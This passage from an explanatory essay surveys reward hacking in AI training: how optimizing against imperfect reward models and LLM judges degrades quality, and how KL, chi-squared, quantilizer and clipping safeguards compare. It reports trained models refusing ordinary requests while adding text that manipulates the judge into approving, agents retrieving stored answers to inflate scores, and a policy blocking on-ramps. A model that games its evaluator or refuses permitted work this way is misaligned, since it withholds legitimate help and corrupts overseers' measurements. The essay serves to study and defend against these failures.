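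The critics did not repeat the human evaluations, and they corrected only one of the three set-ups. The fault was milder for the programs, where the experiment's code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, and the critics doubted that this explained most of the programming result. The story results still show what happens in a narrower case, where the model cannot see the story. Trying to be right then gains it no approval, as in the effort model with k close to zero, so any gain has to come from persuasion. The experiment is weak evidence about what ordinary training does when the model has the information it needs.

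### Stronger judges

Developers now often use a language model as the evaluator, and a stronger one might be harder to exploit. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, treating the scores of a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the ground truth. They fitted smaller judges to those scores, trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters against the judges, and used gpt-oss-120b to score the trained models' outputs.

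Every model trained against a judge that scored immediately ended with top marks from its judge and falling marks from the large model. Larger judges only delayed this. When the judges reasoned at length before scoring, marks from the large model kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then fast, the same shape as in the rare-flaw model.

One model that had done especially well was refusing ordinary requests and adding text that led the judge to approve of the refusal. The experimenters checked over 100 examples and found this strategy in all of them. The large judge model still approved the refusals after several rewrites of its instructions. The strategy also worked on a public benchmark with a different judge, GPT-4.1, where the model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash on about 90% of creative-writing tasks. It won only 39% on a harder set of prompts, and the other two trained models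 did worse on the benchmark.

Accuracy on ordinary outputs did not reveal the problem. A judge that scored immediately using written criteria agreed with the large model slightly better than the best reasoning judge (89.7 against 89.3, where 100 is perfect agreement), but the models trained against it still ended with falling scores from the large model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a similar gap in systems that repeatedly revise their own instructions to get higher scores from a judge. The developers tuned the judge until it matched 80% of human labels on a small sample, but it matched only 51.9% on the full set. In six test suites, runs in which the agents looked up stored answers scored 100%, while honest runs scored between 35% and 89%.

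Lyu and colleagues found that some judges were more resistant. One, built specifically to check answers, accepted each of the 14 known kinds of empty answer on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it in training. A general-purpose model from 2026 accepted each kind on at most 1.5%, so the researchers calculated that a policy would earn too few rewards from it to be worth training. These figures don't cover kinds that are not yet known.

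Human judges face producers that are already good at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) had people discuss British policy questions with an AI system or with another person. On a 100-point scale, the AI system shifted their opinions 8.2 points more than randomly chosen laypeople did, and 5.6 points more than laypeople selected through a tournament. Policy opinions have no correct answer, so the study measures how far a producer can move a judge, but not whether it moves the judge towards error.

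In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used questions about unfamiliar science and technology that have correct answers. They chose 507 human judges so that about half started with a mistaken belief about the topic. When a single AI system argued for one answer, which was right in half the cases, the judges' accuracy did not improve (51.3% before, 48.8% after). When two copies of the system argued for opposite answers, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. AI judges improved less reliably. GPT-5.2 went from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

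Nobody had trained the debaters against these judges, so the experiment tests persuasion by a capable producer, not a search for the judge's mistakes. Carro and colleagues cite two 2026 results on training. Wells and colleagues trained debaters against a weaker AI judge and found that accuracy in mathematics rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found that training by debate reduced exploitation compared with ordinary training on an AI judge's ratings.

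## Limiting selection: KL penalties, caps and other safeguards

Better judges close the loopholes that someone has already found. To reduce exploitation of the rest, developers can also limit how far training or selection goes. The most common limit is the KL penalty in RLHF, which lowers the reward as the policy diverges from the base model, with β setting the penalty's strength. Kwa and colleagues explain why developers hope this will work. A reward model learns from ratings of fairly ordinary outputs, so its errors should be small on such outputs, and a policy that stays close to the base model will mostly produce them. The results of Gao and colleagues fit this explanation, since true quality fell only once the divergence had grown large. Developers often adjust β during training to hold the divergence near a target.

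### How much approval a small divergence can buy

Because KL divergence is an average over the trained policy's own outputs, a policy can make a very rare output many times more common with little increase in divergence, as long as the output stays uncommon. Kwa and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that if approval is heavy-tailed under the base distribution, then for any target M and any ε > 0, some distribution has average approval above M and a KL divergence from the base below ε.

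To construct one, choose a number c and a much larger threshold t. Scale up the probability of every output rated above t by the same factor, until together they have probability c/t, and scale down all the others equally. The outputs above t now contribute at least (c/t) · t = c to average approval. The divergence is at most about

(c/t) · ln(1 / P(U > t))

With a heavy tail, ln(1/P(U > t)) grows more slowly than t, so the KL penalty falls to zero as t rises while the gain stays at c. With an exponential tail, the logarithm grows in proportion to t, so the penalty doesn't fall. With a normal tail, the logarithm grows like t², so the penalty for the same gain increases as t rises.

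Suppose approval follows a Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which has variance 3, and c is 10. Outputs above a high threshold t have an average approval of 1.5t, so average approval rises by 15.

| Threshold t | Base frequency of outputs above t | New frequency | Rise in average approval | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 910,000 | 1 in 10 | 15 | 1.05 |
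| 1,000 | 1 in 910 million | 1 in 100 | 15 | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 910 trillion | 1 in 10,000 | 15 | 0.0024 |

If approval were normal with the same variance, a divergence of 0.15 could raise the average by at most 0.95, and a divergence of 0.0024 by at most 0.12. Theorem 2 shows that, for light tails in general, a limit on the divergence also limits average approval, and the possible gain shrinks to zero as the divergence does.

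Theorem 3 extends the construction to language models, which write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Because the score depends only on the finished text, one can reweight the finished texts as in Theorem 1, then set the probability of each next token to its frequency among the reweighted texts that begin the same way. The resulting policy produces each text with exactly its reweighted probability, and its average divergence per token is no larger than the divergence between the reweighted and original distributions of whole texts.

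Corollary 1 combines these results. If true quality is light-tailed and the reward model's errors make approval heavy-tailed, there is a sequence of policies whose average approval goes to infinity and whose divergence from the base model goes to zero, while their average quality ends no higher than the base model's. The error need not be independent of quality. Quality can also end lower than the base model's: if every output rated above t has a true quality equal to minus its rating, the policies in the table lower average quality by 15 at the same tiny divergence.

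### Whether training would find these policies

The theorems prove that such policies exist, but training may not find them. In the last row of the table, the damaging outputs occur once in 910 trillion draws from the base model, so no training run would find one by luck. Training would have to reach them in small steps, each earning a little more approval than the last.

Kwa and colleagues trained Pythia 1B, a small language model, with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Approval was a reward model's score, which stood in for true quality, plus a heavy-tailed error that depended on how many times the word "the" appeared. They adjusted the KL penalty to aim for a divergence of 0.5. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with more "the"s than usual. Later its outputs consisted largely of that word, and approval passed a billion. Kwa and colleagues caution that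 the result depends on the training settings and that clipping the scores would have prevented it.

With heavy-tailed approval, the penalised objective has no best policy, however large the penalty weight β. Even at β = 100, the policy in the last row gains 15 in approval and incurs a penalty of 0.24. Kwa and colleagues think that in training both approval and divergence would more likely grow without limit, which could allow quality to grow too. They are more pessimistic when developers hold the divergence at a fixed level, because improving quality and exploiting evaluator errors then compete for the same limited divergence.

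At the same KL divergence, training on approval can favour larger errors over higher quality. Suppose true quality is standard normal, the error has the Student-t tail used above, and the policy produces a badly overrated output 1% of the time. Raising average quality by q adds q²/2 nats of KL divergence. A policy that gives up a quality gain of half a point frees 0.125 nats, enough to make its errors about 65 times as large. Once most of the approval comes from errors, average approval also rises about 65-fold.

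### When the KL penalty works

Theorem 4 gives the favourable case. If quality and error are independent and light-tailed and quality has no upper limit, the quality of the optimal policy grows without limit as β falls to zero. The optimal policy's weighting factor, e^(U/β), equals e^(V/β) · e^(X/β). Independence separates the two parts, so the distribution of quality shifts exactly as it would if the evaluator made no errors. (The printed proof instead relies, in its last step, on the infinite limit it is meant to establish.)

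The argument assumes that an optimum exists, which requires the average of e^(U/β) to be finite. Normal error satisfies this at every β, but exponential error does so only when β is large enough, although Kwa and colleagues' definitions count it as light-tailed. For the reader with Laplace errors in the earlier table, an optimum exists only while β is above about 1.22. Expected quality at the optimum is 1/β, so it reaches only 0.82 before the optimum disappears. At lower β, policies can keep raising the objective by concentrating on higher and higher ratings, with no further gain in quality. Theorem 4 therefore needs an error tail lighter than every exponential, as Theorem 6 does.

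A developer can rely on a KL penalty only if they know that the largest errors are rare enough and don't cluster on bad outputs. The penalty also limits real improvement. If quality is normally distributed, a KL target of 0.5 nats means that even selection with a perfect evaluator could raise average quality by only one standard deviation.

### Chi-squared penalties

A penalty that charges more for making rare outputs common would block the construction in Theorem 1. The chi-squared divergence is the average, under the base policy, of (π(x)/π₀(x) − 1)². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, any policy satisfies

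E_π[U] − E_π₀[U] ≤ √(χ² · Var(U))

where Var(U) is the variance of approval under the base policy. In the Student-t example, raising average approval by 15 must therefore cost a chi-squared divergence of at least 15²/3 = 75. The policies in the table cost far more, about 91,000 at t = 1,000 and 9.1 million at t = 100,000. Their chi-squared cost grows in proportion to t while their KL cost vanishes.

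The bound holds for any tail with a finite variance. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, prove related bounds for the Rényi divergences, a family that includes KL at order 1 and ln(1 + χ²) at order 2. Their theorem covers orders above 1 and tails of the form e^(−x^θ), but not power laws. They conclude that penalties of these orders prevent catastrophic Goodhart in the reward model. In experiments with scores deliberately made heavy-tailed, higher-order penalties also kept approval closer to a "gold" reward than KL did.

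Their theorem limits approval, but it does not show that the approval comes from quality. Zhang and colleagues derive the best policy for a chi-squared budget. It gives each output a weight proportional to the amount by which its approval exceeds a threshold s, and no weight below s. This is equivalent to a mixture of policies that each select outputs above a threshold, with thresholds at s and higher. A larger budget raises s. Theorem 5 shows that if the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, expected quality returns to the base average as the budget grows. The chi-squared penalty discourages extreme selection, but it does not prevent this loss of quality if a developer keeps loosening it.

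### A guarantee about quality

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, obtain a guarantee about true quality. They assume only that approval and quality have a positive correlation r under the base policy. The derivation is short. Write u and v for approval and quality, measured in standard deviations from their base averages. Then u = r·v + √(1 − r²)·w, where w has variance 1 and no correlation with v. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the policy's average of w is at most √χ², so

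E_π[v] ≥ (1/r) · (E_π[u] − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

The inequality holds however error depends on quality. It also suggests maximising average approval minus λ√χ², where λ is the standard deviation of approval times √(1 − r²). *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) starts from the same definition and penalty strength.

The guarantee is cautious. Take the earlier reader who was erratic about one kind of bad proposal, whose scores had a correlation of 0.96 with quality. When a funder selects the top share α, χ² is 1/α − 1. At a bar of 2, which 1 proposal in 43 clears, the inequality guarantees an average quality of at least 0.5, but the true average is 2.3. Beyond about the top 1 in 80, the inequality no longer guarantees better-than-average quality, although selection worked best at the top 1 in 700. A funder who stopped at 1 in 80 would give up some quality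 but would never reach the region where selection picks proposals worse than average.

A developer has to estimate r from true quality scores for a sample of ordinary outputs, which is far easier than learning the tail of the error. But if the variance comes mostly from very rare, enormous errors, a modest sample will miss them and overstate r. Laidlaw and colleagues also point out that their theorem shows how to avoid doing worse than the base policy but does not guarantee any improvement.

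They tested penalties in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and insulin dosing, and in RLHF, where a large reward model stood in for true quality. The table gives median true reward over five runs, at the penalty strength that worked best.

| Setting | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on actions | Chi-squared on states and actions visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
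| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −47.6 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Same as on actions |

In all four settings, training without a penalty produced a policy that performed far worse than the base policy. The traffic controller, for example, raised average speed by blocking the on-ramps, which left some cars waiting indefinitely. The largest gains came from penalising differences from the base policy in the situations reached as well as in the actions taken. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step takes nearly the same actions as the base policy, but after many steps it leaves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

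The evidence for chi-squared over KL is weaker. When the penalty applied only to actions, chi-squared did slightly worse than KL in two of the three simulations. In RLHF it beat KL by 0.13, but the standard deviation across KL runs was 0.27. Picking the best penalty strength also requires the true reward, which a real developer does not have. The large reward model that stood in for the true reward was also imperfect, since Laidlaw and colleagues found that a policy could exploit it with enough training.

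### Chi-squared penalties without a reward model

Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains directly on pairs of answers that people have compared. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) replace ln z in the DPO formula with z + ln z, where z is the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one. This adds a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. With rewards between 0 and R and a penalty of strength β, the optimal policy can make an answer more likely by a factor of up to roughly 1 + R/β, compared with e^(R/β) under KL alone. For R = 10 and β = 1, the limits are about 11 and 22,000.

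Huang and colleagues prove that, given enough comparisons, the trained model does nearly as well as any policy whose answers the base model produces often enough. The number needed grows with that policy's chi-squared divergence from the base. The proof assumes bounded rewards and a set of possible models that includes the best one. The best β depends on unknown quantities, and they say it is unclear how to choose it from data.

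More importantly for human oversight, the "true reward" in this theorem is the function that generates the raters' choices, so the guarantee covers errors from having too few comparisons but not errors in the raters' judgment. If raters overrate confident prose, a model that pleases them perfectly still meets the guarantee.

### Caps on selection

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more direct limit called a quantilizer in a paper announced in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). Her example of the problem is an AI system that must make money on the stock market and doesn't consider whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer ranks outputs by approval, keeps the top share q of the base distribution, and picks one of those at random. This is threshold selection with a fixed share, and it makes no output more than 1/q times as likely as it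 was under the base distribution.

The cap carries over to every kind of harm, including kinds nobody has thought of. If H(x) is a harm of zero or more, then

E_π[H] = Σ π(x)·H(x) ≤ (1/q) · Σ π₀(x)·H(x)

so expected harm is at most 1/q times its base level. Taylor also proved that, as the LessWrong post *when to use quantilization* explains, no policy under the same cap achieves higher approval. Varying q therefore traces the best available trade between approval and guaranteed harm.

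The guarantee depends on how often the base distribution produces serious harm. Suppose an untrusted system hides sabotage in 1 proposal in 100,000. A funder who picks at random from the top 1% faces a risk of at most 1 in 1,000. If the system sabotages 1 proposal in 200, the same cap allows a risk of up to 1 in 2. The funder therefore has to know how rare serious harm is among ordinary outputs. The funder also gives up any better proposals that harder selection might have found.

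Best-of-n has a similar cap. An output can win only if it is among the n draws, so selection raises its probability, and the expected harm, by at most a factor of n. The chi-squared divergence of the winner's distribution from the original is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), roughly n/2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz bound, the winner of 100 draws averages at most about 7 standard deviations above the mean approval, however heavy the tail. With normal scores, it averages about 2.5.

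The table compares these methods on the flaw from the previous section, which affects one output in a million and makes the reader rate it 10. It gives the highest average quality each method can reach and the setting that reaches it.

| Method | Best setting | Average quality | Share of flawed outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | β = 0.74 | 1.2 | 10% |
| Chi-squared penalty | No weight below a rating of 4.95 | 2.65 | 6% |
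| Best-of-n | n = 50,000 | 2.8 | 5% |
| Quantilizer | Top 2 in 100,000 | 2.9 | 5% |

The KL penalty does much worse because its optimal policy weights outputs exponentially by rating. A rating of 10 counts for so much more than a rating of 6 that outputs exploiting the flaw dominate before the policy has selected much among ordinary outputs. The other methods weight highly rated outputs in proportion to their ratings, or equally. But choosing these settings requires knowing about the flaw. The quantilizer and best-of-n also need tens of thousands of draws for each answer, which training a policy avoids.

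### Choosing n and stopping early

In best-of-n, the winner's error can grow as √n even when the evaluator's typical error is small. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs cases where best-of-n falls short of the best policy by at least about 0.17 · √n · ε, where ε measures the reward model's typical error. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the winner's average error to about 0.71 · √n · ε, so the worst case grows no faster than √n.

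The inequality from Laidlaw and colleagues can be used to choose n cautiously without knowing the tail of the error. If approval is normal and its correlation with quality is 0.9, the guaranteed improvement peaks at about 0.71 standard deviations of quality near n = 10 and falls to zero between n = 50 and n = 60. If the error is independent and normal, quality keeps rising with n, so stopping at the peak of the guarantee gives up all later improvement.

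A less cautious approach is to measure where quality peaks. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call this peak the hacking threshold. Their method, HedgeTune, uses outputs with both approval and true scores to find the n beyond which true quality stops improving. It can also tune soft best-of-n, which draws n outputs and picks one at random with probability proportional to e^(λU). A smaller λ makes the selection weaker.

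HedgeTune relies on a theorem that quality either moves in one direction as n grows or has a single turning point. The theorem is stated for any bounded true reward, but it fails for some of them. Suppose outputs are ranked by approval, and quality is 1 for the bottom half, 0 for the next 40%, 1 for the next 9% and 0 for the top 1%. The expected quality of the most approved output is 0.59 with one draw, 0.37 with three, 0.71 with 25 and 0.37 again with 100. For best-of-n, the theorem does hold when quality has a single peak as approval rises, which is the case people usually worry about. Otherwise, a developer should check a range of values of n instead of trusting one solution.

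Khalaf and colleagues tested tuned soft selection on 60,000 responses to one prompt, after reversing the relationship between approval and quality at the top of the scale. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5% of responses, tuned soft selection gave about 10% more true reward than plain best-of-n once n reached about 50. They also tested it with small reward models trained on noisy preferences, using 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Tuning found the peak when true quality rose and then fell as selection got stronger, but when the reward model was always at odds with true quality, the best choice was no selection.

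This requires true scores, which Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting from a stronger but more expensive judge. Some of those scores have to be for highly rated outputs. Developers can learn almost nothing about the winner of 10,000 draws from a thousand true scores for random outputs, so it's better to score a few hundred winners at each of several values of n. During training, they can score fresh outputs at intervals and keep the version with the best true score. Both approaches require a stronger judge that doesn't share the first judge's mistakes.

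### Clipping the scores

Developers can also clip the score, lowering every rating above c to c, which removes a heavy upper tail. All outputs that reach c then tie, so an unlimited search picks among them at random, which is the same as threshold selection with the bar at c. For the reader with Student-t errors, clipping at 2.5 gives an unlimited search an average quality of about 0.93. Without clipping, the average falls back to the base value of 0.

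Clipping reduces the gain from selection when the evaluator is reliable. For the reader with normal errors of the same variance, clipping at 2.5 holds average quality at 0.86, while keeping the top 1 in 5,000 by unclipped rating would give 1.9. To choose the threshold, the developer has to know where the ratings stop being reliable. For the reader who is erratic about one kind of bad proposal, clipping at 3 gives an average quality of 2.9, but clipping at 5 gives −1.6.

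Clipping does more harm if true quality is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits are heavy-tailed. If developers clipped its rewards, it would have no reason to take account of huge gains or losses. Suppose developers clip rewards to between −10 and 10. A trade that gains 5 with a probability of 99% and otherwise loses 1,000 has an expected value of about −5, but its average clipped reward is +4.85. Clipping works better when the score is not the real aim. For example, researchers who train agents on Atari games routinely clip changes in score to between −1 and 1.

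Limiting average approval is worse than limiting each score. Kwa and colleagues show that if developers apply a bounded function to the policy's average approval and subtract the KL penalty, all near-optimal policies have quality close to the base policy's average. A policy can get nearly all of the bounded reward from a few enormous evaluator errors, and it then scores higher on the combined objective by reducing its divergence to almost nothing.

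### Combining evaluators

An ensemble combines several evaluators' scores for each output. Khalaf and colleagues list ensembles among the remedies for overoptimization, citing work by Coste and colleagues, and note that such remedies require more resources. How much an ensemble helps depends on how it combines the scores and on whether the evaluators make the same mistakes.

If three readers' errors are independent and follow Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom, a single reader overrates an output by more than 10 about once in 940 outputs. The average of the three does so about once in 8,000, because one enormous error can raise the average that far. The lowest of the three scores does so about once in 800 million, because all three readers must overrate the same output by that much. The error of the lowest score still has a power-law tail, but its exponent is 9 instead of 3.

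Shared mistakes remove most of this benefit. If one output in 10,000 contains a persuasive falsehood that misleads all three readers by more than 10 points, the lowest score overrates at least one output in 10,000 by more than 10 points, and adding similar readers doesn't reduce that rate. Reward models that learn from the same people's ratings are likely to share such mistakes. Taking the lowest score also rejects some good outputs, because a single reader who misses an unusual proposal's merits is enough to give it a low score.

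## Evidence on real evaluators and reward models

Most of these safeguards work better when the developer knows how the evaluator errs. Researchers have measured some of these errors in reward models, and fewer in language models that act as judges. Much of the evidence concerns the evaluator's scores, because they are easier to collect than measurements of true quality.

### The tails of two reward models

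Kwa and colleagues tested two openly available reward models that had done reasonably well on a standard benchmark: a small model based on Pythia 1.4B, and Starling 7B-alpha. They used both to score 30,000 strings of 1,024 random tokens. They also had a chat model, Llama 2 7B-chat, write 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens, each starting from five random tokens, and scored those with Starling.

They then plotted the sorted scores against the values expected from a normal or exponential sample. Scores from a matching distribution form a straight line, and a heavy upper tail bends away from it.

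| Reward model | Text scored | What the plots showed |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-based | Random tokens | Approximately normal |
| Starling | Random tokens | Slight right skew, heavier than normal, with an outlier on the exponential plot |
| Starling | Written by Llama | Left skew, approximately normal, lighter than exponential |

Kwa and colleagues call the second result ambiguous. They give more weight to the third, because a chat model is a more realistic base policy than a random token generator, and they conclude that the scores look light-tailed.

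They also used the Hill estimator, a standard measure of how heavy a tail is. It takes the k highest scores and averages the logarithm of each one's ratio to the next score below the group. For a power law whose tail falls as x^(−a), the estimate settles near 1/a over a range of k. On text written by Llama it never settled, so it gave no sign of a power law. On random tokens it stayed near 0.20 over part of the range, which taken literally means a power law with exponent 5.

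Kwa and colleagues nevertheless consider the estimate consistent with a light tail. A large sample from a standard normal distribution, which has a light tail, gives a Hill estimate of about 0.21 from its top 5% and 0.13 from its top 1%, so a value near 0.20 doesn't distinguish a light tail from a heavy one. Adding a constant to every score also changes the estimate, even though the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary.

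Choosing k is also difficult. *Best-of-Tails* (2026), which uses the Hill estimator to choose a selection rule for each prompt, describes the trade-off. A small k restricts the estimate to the true tail but leaves few scores to average. The standard error is roughly the estimate divided by √k, so an estimate from ten scores can easily be wrong by a third.

### Searching for high scores directly

Random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for sequences that Starling would score highly. They used Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, which repeatedly swaps tokens to raise a score and was developed to get around chat models' safety training. The best sequence scored 2.24, but the log-probability of Llama writing it was about −1,340.

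A policy that writes this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like Llama has a KL divergence from Llama of 13.35 nats, and its average score is only about 0.026 higher. (The paper's printed formulas give these results only if the base average is −0.33 instead of +0.33 and the sign of the log-probability is reversed.) With the same KL divergence, a developer could sample at random from the highest-scoring 1 in 630,000 outputs. If scores are normal, those outputs average about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean. The damaging, low-KL policies that the KL theorems describe for heavy tails did not appear here.

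But the calculation covers only one sequence. If many other sequences score as highly, a policy could make all of them more common at once with a much smaller KL divergence. The KL divergence needed depends on the total probability of all outputs that score above 2.24, which a search that finds one such output does not measure. Kwa and colleagues also acknowledge that a stronger search might find a heavier tail.

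### What a sample of scores cannot show

A sample of 16,000 outputs would almost certainly miss a flaw as rare as the earlier one-in-a-million example, and the plots would still look normal. Even if no output in the sample has a particular flaw, that flaw could still affect up to about 1 output in 5,300 at the 95% confidence level.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove a general limit on how much such rare outputs can matter. If two evaluators differ only on the top share δ of outputs, the expected quality of best-of-n differs between them by at most about n · δ times the range of possible quality. The top 0.1% of outputs can therefore change the result of best-of-32 by at most about 3% of the range, but can change most of the result of best-of-1,000. Gui and colleagues conclude that no finite pool of outputs can show that selection stays safe when choosing among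 more outputs than the pool contains.

In their simulations with Student-t error, quality rose and then fell within 512 draws in every case with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at 512 draws, although in theory it must eventually return to the base average.

The theorems also concern the tail of the error, but a plot of scores shows the tail of quality plus error. If quality and error are independent, a heavy upper tail in the error would also appear in the scores, so light-tailed scores are good evidence of light-tailed error. This inference doesn't hold without independence. Kwa and colleagues note that quality and error could both be heavy-tailed while their sum is not, but they consider this unlikely in practice.

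Gui and colleagues suggest a more direct way to look at the error. On a task where answers are either right or wrong, all wrong answers have the same quality, so any variation in their scores is error. Plotting how quickly wrong answers become rarer as the score rises therefore shows the upper tail of the error. This requires knowing which answers are wrong, and it can't show the tail beyond the scores in the sample.

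Zhang and colleagues also describe common open reward models as approximately light-tailed on prompts like those in the models' training data, so they had to make scores heavy-tailed artificially to test their penalties. The limit to similar prompts matters because training a policy can push it towards outputs that the reward model has never seen.

### Overoptimization against a stand-in for human judgement

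*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao et al., 2022) is the best-known measurement of how quality changes under harder optimization. To avoid paying people for the enormous number of labels the experiment needed, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, to define true quality. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, the gold model labelled the answer it scored higher as the better one. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels, then optimized a language model against each one while tracking the gold score.

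The gold score rose at first and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and the gold score measured relative to the starting policy, two formulas fitted the curves well:

Best-of-n: R = d · (α − β · d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d · (α − β · log d)

The coefficient α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

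Under the best-of-n formula, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If the peak came at n = 100, quality would return to its starting level only at about n = 5 million. Under the reinforcement learning formula, quality returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. Under both formulas, quality then falls without limit, but that part is extrapolation.

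Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimization. In reinforcement learning, the same α fitted reward models of every size, and only β changed. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely did better than chance. A larger language model started out better and gained less from optimization, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

A KL penalty did not help in this experiment. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

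They also used their formula to estimate the benefit of collecting fresh labels during training. If developers cover the distance d in k equal steps and fit a new reward model before each one, each step adds (d/k) · (α − β · log(d/k)). The total exceeds that of a single run by β · d · log k. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, and Gao and colleagues did not test it.

Aouad and colleagues updated the experiment in 2026, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. They drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts and looked for the n at which the average gold score peaked. They wanted to know how high the peak is for a given number of comparisons, M.

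Their theory treats the qualities of different answers as independent and normal with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and reveal nothing about any others. Selection can therefore do no better than find the best compared answer that suits the prompt. If a share p of answers suits any given prompt, the gain in quality is at most

σ · √(2 · ln(1 + 2pM))

With p = 1, increasing the number of labels M 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises this limit on quality by a little over a third, from 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

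The measured peaks also grew slowly with M. For the smallest reward model, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, against 80% for √M and 57% for M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, which is not significantly worse, so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for the exact formula. The pattern also held when Aouad and colleagues added noise that changed about a third of the labels.

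They also looked at the distribution of gold scores for four prompts. In all four, the longer tail was on the side of low scores. Four prompts are too few for a general conclusion, but if this is typical, an evaluator's errors would not need a very heavy tail to dominate the top scores.

### Light-tailed scores and falling quality

These experiments leave the puzzle mentioned earlier: quality fell in the 2022 experiment, although the open reward models that researchers have checked look light-tailed.

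Gao and colleagues showed that the gold score must rise with the score being optimized if quality is normally distributed and the error is independent of quality and either normally distributed or confined to a very narrow range. The gold score fell in their experiments, so either the error had some other distribution or there was another kind of Goodhart effect. They favoured extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to prefer length and keep preferring it after extra length stops helping. They interpreted α as mostly reflecting ordinary noise and β as mostly reflecting failures on unfamiliar outputs.

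This is close to the dependence between error and quality that Kwa and colleagues suspect. If quality fell below its starting level under best-of-n, that would show that the two are dependent. The fitted formula has no lower bound, but a good fit up to about 10 nats is weak evidence about what happens beyond that.

The October 2026 audit by Gui and colleagues gives more direct evidence. They used a public 2024 collection in which four language models each wrote 32 answers per prompt on five tasks, including mathematics, science questions and programming. A program or an answer key can check each answer, so no gold model is needed. They tested 13 reward models on every task, for 65 combinations, and compared the top-scoring eighth of answers with the average answer.

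In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top eighth was at least as good as average. The other six were all on the programming task, where the top eighth was worse than average for nearly half of the 13 reward models.

| Reward model, on programming | Effect of selection | Loss of correctness by best-of-32 |
|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | Best at n = 2, then falls | 5.9 points below its peak |
| Starling-7B | Harmful from the start | 16.5 points |
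| InternLM2-7B | Harmful from the start | 17.1 points |
| Nemotron-340B | Harmful from the start | 7.6 points |

In the last three rows, picking an answer at random would have worked better than keeping the highest-scoring of 32. Independent error cannot cause this, however heavy its tail, so these reward models must tend to overrate wrong answers more than right ones on programming problems. Starling-7B appears to be the model whose scores looked normally distributed to Kwa and colleagues, or a close relative of it. Gui and colleagues did not establish why the reward models gave the wrong programs high scores, and the effect depended on which language model had written the programs.

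Gui and colleagues also compared ways of predicting when a cap on n would help. The spread of the top scores was useless as a predictor, with an AUC of 0.355, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A developer who looks only at the shape of the scores, as in the tail plots, therefore learns almost nothing about this kind of failure. The measured correctness of the top answers had an AUC of 0.983, and an ordinary measure, how often the reward model ranks a right answer above a wrong one, had an AUC of 0.972. Unlike the rare flaws in the earlier examples, the worst failures here were visible without special attention to the tail.

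A cap chosen on half the data raised correctness on the other half by 9.2 points in the six bad combinations and by 0.9 points on average across all 65. These results cover n up to 32, so they cannot rule out failures in a longer search.

In a second test, Gui and colleagues drew 256 answers to each problem in two sets of mathematics questions and scored them with four reward models. When the reward models were given both the question and the answer, correctness never fell by a statistically significant amount. When they were given only the answer, correctness with one of them peaked at n = 4 and had fallen 6 points by n = 256. That loss mostly disappeared when the researchers hid the question but kept the usual chat format, so the format change may have caused the loss.

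*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports worse results on one of the same sets, the school-level problems of GSM8K, where best-of-n under several reward models improved and then declined as n grew. The paper proposes subtracting an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty about each answer from that answer's score, and reports steady improvement with this correction. The two papers may disagree because they used different models, or because Gui and colleagues counted a decline only if it was statistically significant.

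### Language models as judges

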